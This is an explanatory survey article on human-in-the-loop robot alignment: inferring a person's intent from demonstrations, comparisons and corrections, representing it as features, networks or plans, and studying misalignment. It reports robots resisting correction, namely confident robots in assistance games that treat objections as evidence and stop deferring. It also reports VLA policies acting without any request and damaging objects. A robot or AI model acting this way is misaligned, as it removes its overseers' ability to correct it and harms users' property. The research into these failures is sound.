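# Human-in-the-loop alignment of robots: how human intent is elicited, represented and checked

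## What it means for a robot to do what a person intends

Human-in-the-loop alignment of robots means getting a robot to behave as a particular person wants, using signals the person gives before, during or after the robot acts. A signal may be a demonstration, a choice between two motions, a push on the robot's arm or a spoken remark. The field draws on control engineering, machine learning and human–robot interaction research, and it covers fixed arms, arms on wheeled bases and humanoids.

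In a standard example, a person asks a robot arm to bring a cup of coffee from the far end of a desk. The arm picks up the cup, carries it in a straight line over an open laptop and sets it down within the person's reach. Nothing spills, and the robot did what the request literally said, but the person would not want the coffee carried that way again. Versions of this example appear across the literature. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the person objects, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists efficiency, the angle of the mug and its distance from the user's possessions as things that may matter on such a trip.

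Intent is what the person wants from the robot's behaviour, including unstated conditions on how the task is done. A task failure occurs when the robot does not meet the task's success criterion, for example when a cup it was asked to bring never arrives. An intent deviation occurs when the robot acts against what the person wanted, whether or not the task counts as completed. A robot that drops the cup onto a laptop keyboard fails the task and deviates from intent. A robot that stops short because the laptop blocks every path also fails the task, but the person may well have wanted it to stop.

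Whether a fault counts as a task failure or as a deviation from intent depends on how the designer writes the success criterion. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a test suite for robotic manipulation, includes conditions on the process in its criterion. To succeed in its jelly-handling task, the robot must lift, return and release the jelly with no damage at any point. Under a looser criterion, the run could succeed despite the same damage, which would then count as a deviation from intent. A designer can add any condition to the criterion this way, provided they think of it.

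### States, policies, rewards

A state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, such as the robot's joint angles and the positions of the cup and laptop. An action is what the robot does next, such as moving its gripper slightly. A policy is the function, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next actions. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A rollout is one such run, recorded for training or evaluation.

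A reward function scores behaviour, and its designers mean the score to be higher the better the behaviour matches intent. A common form is a weighted sum,

R(τ; θ) = θ · Φ(τ),

where τ is a trajectory, Φ(τ) is a list of its features and θ is a list of weights. A feature is a measurable property that may matter to the person. For the coffee, one feature could be the length of the path and another the distance that the cup travels above the laptop; the weights then express how much the person minds each. If Φ has no entry for the laptop, no setting of θ can express the wish to avoid it, a mismatch that researchers call representation misalignment.

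Many current robots have no explicit reward. They run a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes as a large network, usually a transformer, that maps camera images, a language instruction and the robot's state to control signals. Examples are π0 and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T from Nvidia. Anything the model has learned about what people want is in its trained parameters, and nobody can read it from them as a list of reward weights.

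### Completed tasks with something wrong in them

Robotics researchers mostly report success rates, which don't measure deviations from what the person intended. Two groups have measured some of these deviations. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language-action models on 80 simulated household tasks. They recorded a collision whenever the robot shifted an object unrelated to the task by more than 1 cm, rotated one by more than 0.1 radians, or pressed on fixed furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. On tidy surfaces, π0.5 succeeded in 70% of runs and succeeded without a collision in 66%. With clutter in the robot's path, π0.5's figures were 61% and 48%, and π0's were 47% and 33%. Roughly a fifth of π0.5's successes in clutter, and nearly a third of π0's, therefore included a collision that doesn't affect the success rate.

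In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) found much wider gaps when they had the simulator track damage to each object. GR00T, used without extra training for the tasks, opened a microwave door in 92% of runs but did so without damage in only 4%. A policy they trained to wipe a countertop finished in every run, but safely in only 35%. They also tested policies on a real arm, with tasks that included shelving a cereal box beside fragile objects and pouring water near a laptop. One policy, trained on demonstrations from operators who saw no damage readings, completed the task in 70% of its 20 trials but did so safely in only 5%. Another, trained after the researchers had removed the damaging demonstrations, completed it in 75% of trials and did so safely in 65%. Twenty trials is a small sample, but such a large difference in safety is unlikely to be due to chance, and the completion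 rate hardly changed.

These measurements are only proxies for intent. A person might not care about a nudged tissue box, and the coffee delivery would pass both tests, since the cup touches nothing and no liquid lands on the laptop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a yes-or-no outcome in a cup-carrying task can also hide things such as retries, human assistance and excessive force. The collision and damage figures are best read as evidence that current systems often complete tasks without behaving acceptably. Neither group measured how often this happens by the standards of the particular person at the desk.

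### Turning a signal into a belief about reward

If the robot cannot be given the person's reward function, it has to infer one from what the person does. That takes an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and the usual one is the Boltzmann choice model. It treats any human signal as a choice c from a set of options, and gives each option a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

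P(c | θ) = exp(β R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β R(c′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person could have chosen. Better options are more likely, and mistakes are possible.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that this one formula can cover feedback as different as comparing two motions and pressing an off switch. The formula needs the set of options and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, because the reward function can score only behaviour. When a person compares two motions, the options are those motions and no translation is necessary. When a person hits the off switch, the options are to press it or leave it alone. Pressing translates into what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still, and leaving it alone translates into what the robot was about to do. The press is then evidence that stopping has a higher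 reward than continuing. The paper also justifies the exponential form as the distribution that assumes least (has maximum entropy) about a person whose choices fall, on average, a fixed amount short of the best available.

Bayes' rule turns the model around. The robot starts with a prior belief P(θ) over possible weights and updates it after each signal:

P(θ | c) ∝ P(c | θ) P(θ).

Weights that would have made the person's choice likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

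An invented example illustrates the update. The robot can carry the coffee along a straight route of 1.0 m, of which 0.4 m lies above the laptop, or take a detour of 1.4 m that avoids the laptop. It considers two possible reward functions and gives each a probability of one half. Under the first, the person cares only about length, so the routes score −1.0 and −1.4. Under the second, each metre above the laptop also carries an extra penalty three times that of a metre of ordinary travel, so the straight route scores −2.2 and the detour still scores −1.4. The robot shows the person both routes, and the person picks one. The table gives the probability that the robot then assigns to the second reward function.

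| β | Person picks the detour | Person picks the straight route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 34% |
| 5 | 89% | 2% |

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0, the person is modeled as choosing at random, so the choice carries no information. As β goes to infinity, the person is modeled as never erring, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must score at least as high as every alternative. Between these extremes, β determines how much the robot infers from one choice. The right-hand column shows the risk of assuming too high a β. If the person wants the laptop protected but picks the straight route by mistake, a robot that assumes a β of 5 all but rules out the truth after a single answer, while one that assumes a β of 1 can still correct the error with the next answer. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in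 *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved that the robot's confidence rises with the assumed β, and found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

β appears in the formula only as a multiplier of the reward, so its value has no meaning until the reward's scale is fixed. Many researchers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on learning from people's preferences between language-model outputs, still calls the model the standard one for human decision-making. The model's known weakness is that people make systematic errors, which a single noise parameter does not describe.

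### The loop from signal to check

The update is one step in a cycle. A person gives a signal, and the robot interprets it and stores the interpretation as features, reward weights or changed network parameters. The robot then acts on what it has stored. Its actions are checked by the person watching, by a runtime monitor (a program that raises an alarm during the run) or by an evaluator who reviews the recording afterwards. The findings can become the next signal.

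*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* sets out this cycle explicitly. The robot executes the best trajectory under its current features and weights. The person compares it with the trajectory they had imagined and says what is wrong. The method then revises the features, and the robot plans again. This relies on the person watching the motion and spotting the mismatch, which is reasonable in a laboratory but less so when someone has sent the robot for coffee so they can keep working.

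An error can enter at any point in the cycle. The person may have demonstrated the delivery on a day when the laptop was in a bag, so the signal contained no information about it. The person may have steered around the laptop, but the robot treated the curve as accidental. The stored intent may be right, but the arm swings wide. All three errors may also occur together, with nobody checking. These cases can look identical from the outside, but each needs a different repair.

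### Misalignment in the plan, in the motion and between them

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose robots by where the fault lies, into hazards that depend on context, malicious actors, and misalignment. It defines misalignment as behaviour that violates the values of the people affected, or of society, even though the user meant no harm. Alignment in this sense concerns whether a robot should do something, rather than whether it could.

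They then locate misalignment at three levels:

- *Reasoning misalignment:* the robot's internal plan already ignores a norm. Their example is a robot that works out how to turn off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. The fault exists before anything moves.
- *Action misalignment:* the plan is fine and the execution is not. A robot plans to pick up a bag of chips, grasps it too hard and crushes the chips. It has picked up the bag.
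- *Reasoning-action misalignment:* the plan and the behaviour disagree. The robot produces a sensible-sounding plan and contradicts it in motion, or it behaves correctly for the wrong internal reasons.

The coffee delivery could be any of these failures. If the robot plans to take the shortest path, its reasoning is faulty. If it plans to go around the laptop but its arm cuts the corner because the controller is imprecise, the failure is action misalignment. If it announces the detour but its policy takes no account of the announcement, the plan does not determine the behaviour. This last case is the worst for a supervisor, who would have read the plan and relaxed.

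Sinha and colleagues' taxonomy is conceptual and does not include how often each kind of deviation occurs. It also assumes the robot has a plan that someone can inspect, which the simpler VLAs lack. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six VLA policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. All six started moving in every one of 200 runs, and five completed a task nobody had requested, in 30.5% to 94% of runs depending on the policy. Adding "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. Jang and colleagues trace the behavior to the training data, which pair every input with a demonstrated action and so contain no example of holding still. This is an intent deviation, but without a stated plan it makes little sense to ask whether the reasoning or the action was at fault. A success rate would not reveal this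 failure, because it measures only whether the robot does what someone asked.

### What physical action changes

Chatbots also have to infer what people want from limited signals, but the problem is harder for robots, first because some of the harm they can do is permanent. A user can discard a chatbot's bad paragraph and ask for another, but can't undo the damage when a robot soaks a laptop. Balaji and colleagues build this into their simulator by giving every object a health value that starts at 100 and can only fall. For liquids, the damage at each moment is Λ · max(n − C, 0), where n is the number of liquid particles touching a part of the object, C is the number that part tolerates, and Λ is how fast damage builds up beyond that. Electronics get a low C and a high Λ.

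Physical trials are also slow and expensive. Li and colleagues ran each policy 3,200 times in simulation for their main comparison, while Balaji and colleagues gave each of theirs 20 real runs. Sinha and colleagues add that physical runs are dangerous and seldom include the rare events that matter most, and that collecting data to teach a robot to behave well in danger may require endangering people and robots. A robot therefore has to learn a lot from a few human signals, which is why the assumptions behind the update matter so much.

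Robot motion is also continuous. A typical command to an arm is a small shift and rotation of the gripper plus an instruction to open or close it, and the force of a grasp can take any value from gentle to crushing. Li and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for giving the same mark to a 2 mm nudge of a cup and a sweep that knocks it off the table. Their own cut-offs are better, but they still had to choose where to set them. Continuity also complicates the inference, because the sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over everything the person could have done. For a demonstrated motion, that means every possible trajectory, so practical systems approximate the sum or settle for the single best-fitting θ.

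Most of what the person wants also goes unsaid. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, someone who says "Clean the kitchen" expects the robot not to mix bleach with ammonia. They consider it infeasible to list every such condition. Even a stated condition may have unstated exceptions. In one test scenario from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot carrying a cup must keep away from a laptop if the cup is open, but may pass straight over it if the cup is closed. The instruction "keep away from the laptop" is therefore too broad, and the robot needs a feature for the lid as well as one for the laptop to handle both cases correctly.

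## How a robot stores what a person wants

A robot that should treat open and closed cups differently must store that distinction. Current systems store a person's wishes in one of four forms: a weighted sum of features, a neural network that outputs a reward, the parameters and prompt of a policy, or a plan in ordinary language. The choice affects whether people can read the stored intent, whether they can change one part without changing the rest, and whether it still applies when the surroundings change, such as when someone moves a laptop.

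| Store | How to inspect it | How to change it | In a new situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | Read the features and weights | Edit a weight, add or remove a feature | Applies if the listed features still cover what matters |
| Reward network | Score test motions and look for patterns | Retrain on more feedback | Reliable mainly near its training data |
| Policy | Run it and watch | Reword the prompt or retrain | Depends on how varied the training data were |
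| Language plan | Read the plan and the skills it calls | Add a sentence | Draws on a language model's general knowledge, within what the skills allow |

### Weights, networks, policies and plans

The weighted sum is the easiest representation to read. One of the two reward functions in the earlier coffee example amounts to a weight of −1 for each metre of travel and a further −3 for each metre travelled over the laptop. A reader can tell from these weights that the robot will travel up to three metres further to avoid one metre over the laptop, and can make it more careful by changing one of them. The second feature measures the cup's position relative to the laptop, so the weights still apply if the laptop is moved to the other end of the desk. The weakness of a weighted sum is that somebody has to think of every feature.

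A reward network removes that burden by scoring raw positions or camera images directly, but a few demonstrations are rarely enough to determine what the person wants. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that one demonstration of steering a cup around a laptop is also consistent with a preference for curved paths. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, measured the effect with a simulated arm carrying a coffee mug, scoring its motion from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). When they moved the laptop after training, a reward learned directly from raw positions scored 0.38, the same as their random baseline.

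An end-to-end policy has no separate reward to read or edit. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an arm that learned to pick up bags of chips by imitating several operators. It often squeezes the middle of the bag, and a user who wants the chips intact has no parameter to adjust. Some policies contain an internal code that researchers call intent, in a narrower sense of the word. In *CIALLO* (Choo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the code consists of two vectors of 512 numbers that describe the next short stretch of motion in a form that different robots can share. This code is useful for control. With 20 demonstrations per task, the *CIALLO* policy succeeded in 76.7% of trials on two real arms, against 70.0% for a fully retrained π0. But no part of the code corresponds to a person's preference, such as a wish about laptops.

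Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, represent the task in language. Their system, released in September 2026, connects a general vision-language model, GPT Astra, to a Unitree G1 humanoid without a learned vision-language-action (VLA) model between them. The robot first explores a kitchen and builds a simulated copy of it. The model then carries out requests by calling skills for navigating, picking, placing and opening drawers, and revises its next step when a skill fails. In one of two demonstrations, a person asks for forgotten medicine that is out of view, and the robot locates the drawer from stored images and fetches the medicine. A supervisor can read each skill call, and the user can change the plan with a new sentence. But the placing skill takes a release point as its target, so a wish about the route to that point can take effect only if some skill accepts a route as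 an input.

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, combine language with explicit scoring. One language model discusses the person's purpose with them until they approve a written version. Another breaks it into weighted "missions", and a third writes a Python function for each mission that equals zero when the mission is complete and grows as the robot gets further from completing it. They object to end-to-end control because it offers no explicit goals to interpret or regulate. But in their own design, the person approves the written purpose and never sees the functions, so a mistake in writing the functions could go unnoticed. The missions are also end states, such as having an object in hand, so they suit sorting apples better than a condition on how to carry coffee.

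### How different features lead to the wrong reward

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues formalise what goes wrong when the robot's features differ from the person's. The person observes a scene as o_H and reduces it to what matters for the task, φ_H(o_H). The robot applies its own feature map to its own observations, giving φ_R(o_R). The person judges behaviour with a reward r_H(φ_H(o_H)) and gives demonstrations and corrections accordingly, but the robot interprets these as evidence about a reward r_θ(φ_R(o_R)). If φ_R lacks something that φ_H contains, the robot attributes the person's choices to the wrong cause.

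More data of the same kind does not make up for a missing feature. In an invented example, a person carries coffee past a desk every morning. On half the mornings a laptop is on the desk, and the person takes a 1.4 m detour around it. On the other half the laptop is in a bag, and they take the straight 1.0 m route. The robot's only feature is path length, so it sees someone who chooses the longer route half the time. Under the Boltzmann choice model, the best-fitting weight on length is then zero. The robot infers that the person doesn't care how far the cup travels, when they care about both distance and the laptop. This wrong conclusion is tentative after ten mornings and nearly certain after ten thousand.

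Bobu and colleagues propose a measure of how well two representations align:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R).

The sum runs over the situations the person and robot might encounter. The first term measures how closely the person's features can be rebuilt from the robot's. The second penalizes each dimension the robot uses, with weight λ, because irrelevant dimensions make accidental correlations more likely. Bobu and colleagues restrict F to linear transformations so that a few examples from the person are enough to fit it. A raw camera image may contain everything the person cares about, but its many dimensions bring a large penalty. A short feature list that omits the laptop does poorly on the first term. Since nobody can write down a real person's φ_H, the formula works better as a definition of the target than as a test an engineer could run.

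*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* sorts the possible faults into three kinds. A feature may be missing, like the laptop above. A feature may be superfluous, such as the distance to a wooden bowl, which gets a weight even though the person doesn't care about it. Or a feature may be at the wrong level of abstraction. If a person cares about electronics but the robot tracks only laptops, it will carry coffee over a phone.

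### Correcting the feature list in words

Peng and colleagues' method, ALGAE, finds features missing from the robot's reward. The robot plans its best motion under the current reward and pairs it with a motion the person demonstrated. A language model receives both, proposes a feature that would explain the difference, and writes code to compute it. The robot then relearns the weights and repeats the process until its motion is close enough to the demonstration. Comparing motions helped in the test with the moved laptop, where ALGAE scored 0.93 and asking the language model to list all plausible features in advance scored 0.54. It helped little when the preference was to keep away from a person and that person moved, where the scores were 0.53 and 0.50. The experiments also made ALGAE's task easier by comparing motions on the true features to decide when to stop, and a deployed robot wouldn't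 know those features.

ALGAE can only add features. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing*, came out in October 2026 and also repairs superfluous and wrongly abstracted ones. The person watches the robot's motion and types a correction, and a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) then edits the feature list in three steps:

1. **ADD.** The model judges whether the existing features already account for the correction. If they don't, it names one new feature and writes code for it.
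2. **GENERALIZE.** The model infers the purpose behind the correction, such as protecting electronics from spills. It then checks each feature against that purpose and, where appropriate, replaces a narrow feature with a broader one. The number of features stays the same.
3. **MASK.** The model considers the features one at a time and removes those that are irrelevant to the task.

ADD comes first so that the other two steps also process the new feature. MASK comes last because a feature should be in its final form before its relevance is judged. Any other order would require repeated passes to reach a consistent list. Language determines only which features count, and the robot learns their weights from demonstrations using maximum-entropy inference.

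A five-stage coffee sequence from the same work shows why a robot may need all three operations over time. The person first sees only a bowl on the table, wrongly believes it matters, and tells the robot to go near it, so ADD creates a bowl feature. A laptop then appears, the person objects to the risk of a spill, and ADD creates a laptop feature. When the bowl and laptop overlap, the two features pull the arm in opposite directions, so the person tells the robot to ignore the bowl and MASK removes the bowl feature. In the fourth stage, a phone lies beside the laptop. The robot avoids both and the person is satisfied, but the robot has no feature for the phone. Reading its feature list would reveal this, but its behavior doesn't until the fifth stage, when someone takes the laptop away and the robot stops protecting the phone. After one more correction, GENERALIZE turns the laptop feature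 into one for electronics.

The researchers tested whether all three operations were necessary in seven scenarios on 9-by-9 grids. In the kitchen scenario, the robot must avoid a stove and a kettle, the fridge is a distraction, and the correction mentions only the stove. They compared FLEX with ALGAE, a method that starts from an exhaustive list and only masks, and a single open-ended request to rewrite the list. Scores again run from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best.

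| Edits needed | ALGAE (adds only) | Masks only | Single request | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

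A score of 0.59 is low, since a random baseline scored between 0.53 and 0.62 in Peng and colleagues' own tests, which used smaller grids. The single request used the same language model as FLEX and did very well in one scenario, but it scored only 0.64 in the simplest one, so much of FLEX's advantage seems to come from asking narrower questions.

In 105 isolated trials of each FLEX operation, ADD produced the wrong edit in 8.6%, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If those errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one wrong edit, which matters for a robot that accumulates corrections over months.

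Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then corrected three of the methods through five-stage sequences with coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX significantly above ALGAE on task performance, on understanding their intent and on avoiding unintended changes. Between FLEX and the masking method, only the difference in understanding was significant. Ease of use did not differ significantly in either comparison. Participants watched a simulated arm because some of the competing methods produced erratic motions. The researchers later combined the participants' typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real Franka arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

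The study gave participants a preference and showed them the ideal motion beside the robot's, so it tested whether they could explain a known difference. That is easier than noticing that something is wrong and working out why. The scene descriptions also labelled the laptop and phone as "electronic", and the prompts limited generalisation to such labels. A robot working from camera images would have to supply those labels itself. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal ones. FLEX also doesn't account for how strongly a person feels, so a request to stay *even further* from the laptop doesn't change the weight.

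### Teaching a feature by hand or from video

Some features are easier to show than to describe. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues let a person teach one by moving the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person starts with the gripper directly above it and moves outwards until the distance feels comfortable. In an earlier version of the work, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the person teaches an arm to keep a cup upright by starting with the cup upside down and rotating it.

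The person never has to put a number on anything. Their movement, called a feature trace, only implies that each state has a higher feature value than the states after it. The robot trains a small network φ to reproduce that order, with

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

A trace of 31 states, about the average in the experiments, contains 465 such ordered pairs, so the method gets a lot of training data from little effort. A second term in the training objective makes all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one.

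On a real seven-jointed arm, an expert needed only four traces to teach simple features such as the distance from the laptop. Twelve people new to the method then gave ten traces per feature by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. Adding one of these features to a partly complete reward gave better results than training a deep network on expert demonstrations. But when the researchers built the whole reward from novices' features, the advantage disappeared. The mouse interface may partly explain this, and the competing network had expert data from the real arm. The result still suggests that errors in several novice-taught features add up. The method also requires people to know which feature they want to teach and to be able to show it as a movement. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues give comfort as an example of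 a feature too abstract to show this way.

These experiments gave the robot the positions of all objects. When a robot works from images, its features are the outputs of a vision network, which may not match what matters to the person. *What Matters to You* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposed using all of the person's feedback to correct that network. The person ranks sets of three videos, and the method adjusts the network until videos the person regards as similar in quality have similar internal representations. The reward for a new motion then depends on how close its representation is to that of a video of preferred behaviour.

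Tian and colleagues (2024) measured how much feedback this takes. A simulated arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time, and a program with access to the true reward provided the rankings in place of a person. The trained policy succeeded about 70% of the time with 150 ranked sets, about 58% with 50, and about 45% with 25. When a network learned to predict reward directly from the same 150 rankings, the resulting policy succeeded at most about 10% of the time. Maps of what each network relied on help explain the gap. The directly trained network responded to the robot's arm and the background, whereas the adjusted network responded to the objects and the goal.

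On real hardware, Tian and colleagues used 20 human rankings to generate many synthetic ones, which they used to retrain existing policies for three tasks, including the bag of chips. They estimate that this cut the human feedback required by a factor of five, a considerable saving given that collecting 200 rankings for one task had taken them about a day. But the resulting features are still numbers inside a network. A map can show where the network is responding, but it contains no entry that the person could delete.

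### Explicit rewards and end-to-end policies

These results favour explicit features when feedback is scarce. They do not show that explicit rewards outperform modern end-to-end policies, because none of the experiments on feature lists and traces tested such a policy. The networks used for comparison learned from a few dozen demonstrations at most, whereas a model like π0.5 starts from a very large body of robot data. The tasks also suited explicit rewards, because moving a held object past a few obstacles is easy to score and plan. Nobody has a comparable list of features for wiping a counter or folding a shirt, and a reward is of little use if the robot can't find a motion that scores well.

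End-to-end policies can perform such tasks from camera images, which is a large practical advantage, but they have no place to store a preference such as "not over the laptop" and no way to confirm that it is there. A user can put the preference in a prompt, but Jang and colleagues found that an explicit instruction not to move stopped none of six policies, which is a reason not to rely on prompts. Tian and colleagues' hardware experiments suggest a sensible arrangement in which a large policy supplies the skill and a separate reward, learned from the user, corrects how the policy uses it. Using a readable list of features for that correction would be better still, though it would need a vision system good enough to compute the features.

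### Keeping more than one possible reward

All of these stores can hold a single best guess, and a robot that treats its guess as final has no reason to respond to objections. Assistance games are meant to give it that reason. Fern and colleagues described the idea in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), but only the person knows its parameters θ. The robot keeps a probability for each possible θ, updates it as the person acts, and chooses actions that maximise the expected shared reward.

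A robot that is unsure which reward function is right can expect a better score if it lets the person choose. If the two reward functions in the earlier coffee example are equally likely, the straight route has an expected score of −1.6 and the detour −1.4. A person who chooses correctly will take the straight route when only length matters, scoring −1.0, and the detour when the laptop matters too, scoring −1.4. The expected score is then −1.2, which is 0.2 better than the robot's best option alone, so deferring is worthwhile if the penalty for waiting is less than 0.2. If the robot is already 98% sure that the laptop doesn't matter, the gain falls to 0.016, and almost any penalty for waiting outweighs it.

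The main objection rests on the same arithmetic. The robot is uncertain only about which reward on its list is the right one. If the true reward isn't on the list, the robot can still become confident in one of the others, as it did with the ten thousand mornings above. It then has no reason to defer to the person, even though it is wrong. If the person objects, the robot treats the objection as more evidence about which reward on the list is right.

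One approach is to have the robot detect when no reward on its list explains the person's behaviour well. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues apply this to physical corrections. When no reward explains a person's push well, their robot asks for a new feature.

Another reply is to make the list of possible goals much longer. This was impractical until recently because planning under uncertainty about the reward quickly becomes intractable, and earlier studies used fewer than 20 goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the design. Assistants trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because their early guesses about the house were usually wrong and reduced their reward. AssistanceZero separates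 prediction from planning, using a network to predict the design and the person's next actions and a search procedure to plan from those predictions.

With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about 27% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others like them. This is strong evidence that the number of possible goals is no longer a barrier by itself, at least in simulation. It doesn't answer the objection, because every house a participant could want is some arrangement of blocks on the grid, so the assistant's list of possible goals always included the true one. There is no complete list of what a person might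 care about on a desk.

A robot can be impossible to correct even when the person's true goal is among those it considers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who take turns stacking blocks into one of two shapes. Two blocks are already in place. Shape A needs a block at the side next, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A and places a block at the side. A perfectly rational builder would always make that move for A and half the time for B, so a robot that gave A a prior probability of b now gives it 2b/(1 + b). If b was 0.2, A's probability rises only to one third, and the robot completes B. Placing the block on top instead would confirm B. Whenever b is below one third, the person has no move that stops the robot from building the wrong shape.

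The error is to treat the person as if they were working alone. Someone who wants B and knows the robot is watching would do better to place the block on top, which leaves no doubt, so a block at the side signals A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, a robot that reasons this way identifies the goal in one step whatever its initial belief, and that the calculation is fast enough to run during the task. Critics worry that real people don't choose their moves to be informative. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that this reasoning makes the robot more responsive to the person's actions even when its model of the person is inaccurate. They demonstrate the method only in the block-building game, and it still depends on the list of goals, so a person who wanted a third shape could not signal it with any move.

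## Learning intent from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, either through the robot or with their own hands. A robot can copy the recorded actions, which produces a policy, or infer what the person was trying to achieve, which produces a reward function. Both approaches depend on what the recording contains, and every recording method loses something the person knew or felt.

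### Recording a demonstration

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot arm with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a second arm, and the robot logs its camera images and the commands it receives. In hand-guiding, also called kinesthetic teaching, the person moves the arm through the task by hand while the motors only cancel its weight. For human video, the person wears a camera and does the task by hand, without a robot.

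Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, asked eight people to teach a robot three tasks by hand-guiding, by joystick and by gestures in the air. The robot then replayed each recorded motion, usually at least three times. The table gives the share of replays that succeeded and the average length of a demonstration.

| Method | Picking up a peg | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
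|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guiding | 88%, 17 s | 83%, 20 s | 58%, 24 s |
| Joystick | 99%, 26 s | 80%, 39 s | 53%, 65 s |
| Gestures | 93%, 38 s | 72%, 42 s | 49%, 75 s |

With eight participants, the differences in success are too small to rank the methods, but hand-guiding was clearly faster. Most failures were slipped grasps and poor alignment, so people generally understood the task but had trouble conveying the motion.

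*How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) tested how well policies learn from data collected by different methods, which replaying the demonstrations can't show. It used 100 demonstrations per method and task, all from one person. Hand-guided data produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but did worse for pressing a sanitizer pump. Hand-guiding records the arm's positions but not the commands that would produce them, so the researchers had to replay each motion to recover the commands. When the arm presses on something, its position gives little information about how hard it should push. Teleoperation records the commands, but an operator using a simple controller can't feel the contact. Most of the 12 people in the user study would choose teleoperation for collecting a large dataset, because moving an arm by hand is tiring. Mixing a few hand-guided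 demonstrations with teleoperated ones gave policies that performed 20% better on average than those trained on data from a single method.

The method used to record a demonstration can also distort the evidence it provides about intent. Li, Cui and Sadigh treat a recorded action as the person's intended action altered by the interface, and note that joystick-style controllers make straight lines easy. Someone using a joystick to steer a robot carrying a cup of coffee might take it over the corner of a laptop because curving around it is awkward. A robot that assumes the person freely chose this path would conclude that they don't mind coffee passing over the laptop.

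### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning treats demonstrations as a supervised learning problem. Each recorded moment supplies an observation o and the action a that the person took, and training adjusts the policy π to make those actions likely:

maximise Σ log π(a | o).

VLAs learn mostly from versions of this objective, with the instruction added to the observation. The method is appealing largely because it needs no reward function, features or planner.

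Its best-known weakness is compounding error. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes how a small error can take the robot into a state that the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes a larger error and moves further from the demonstrations. For example, an arm carrying coffee may drift a centimetre below the demonstrated path, where the camera image is slightly unfamiliar and the next action is slightly worse.

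Suppose a policy has an independent 0.1% chance of error at each step. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, a ten-second run has 500 steps, and the chance that it contains no error is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. How much the errors matter depends on whether the robot recovers. If it always recovers at once, an average run has 0.5 bad steps. If it never recovers, every step from the first error onwards is bad, and the average rises to about 107.

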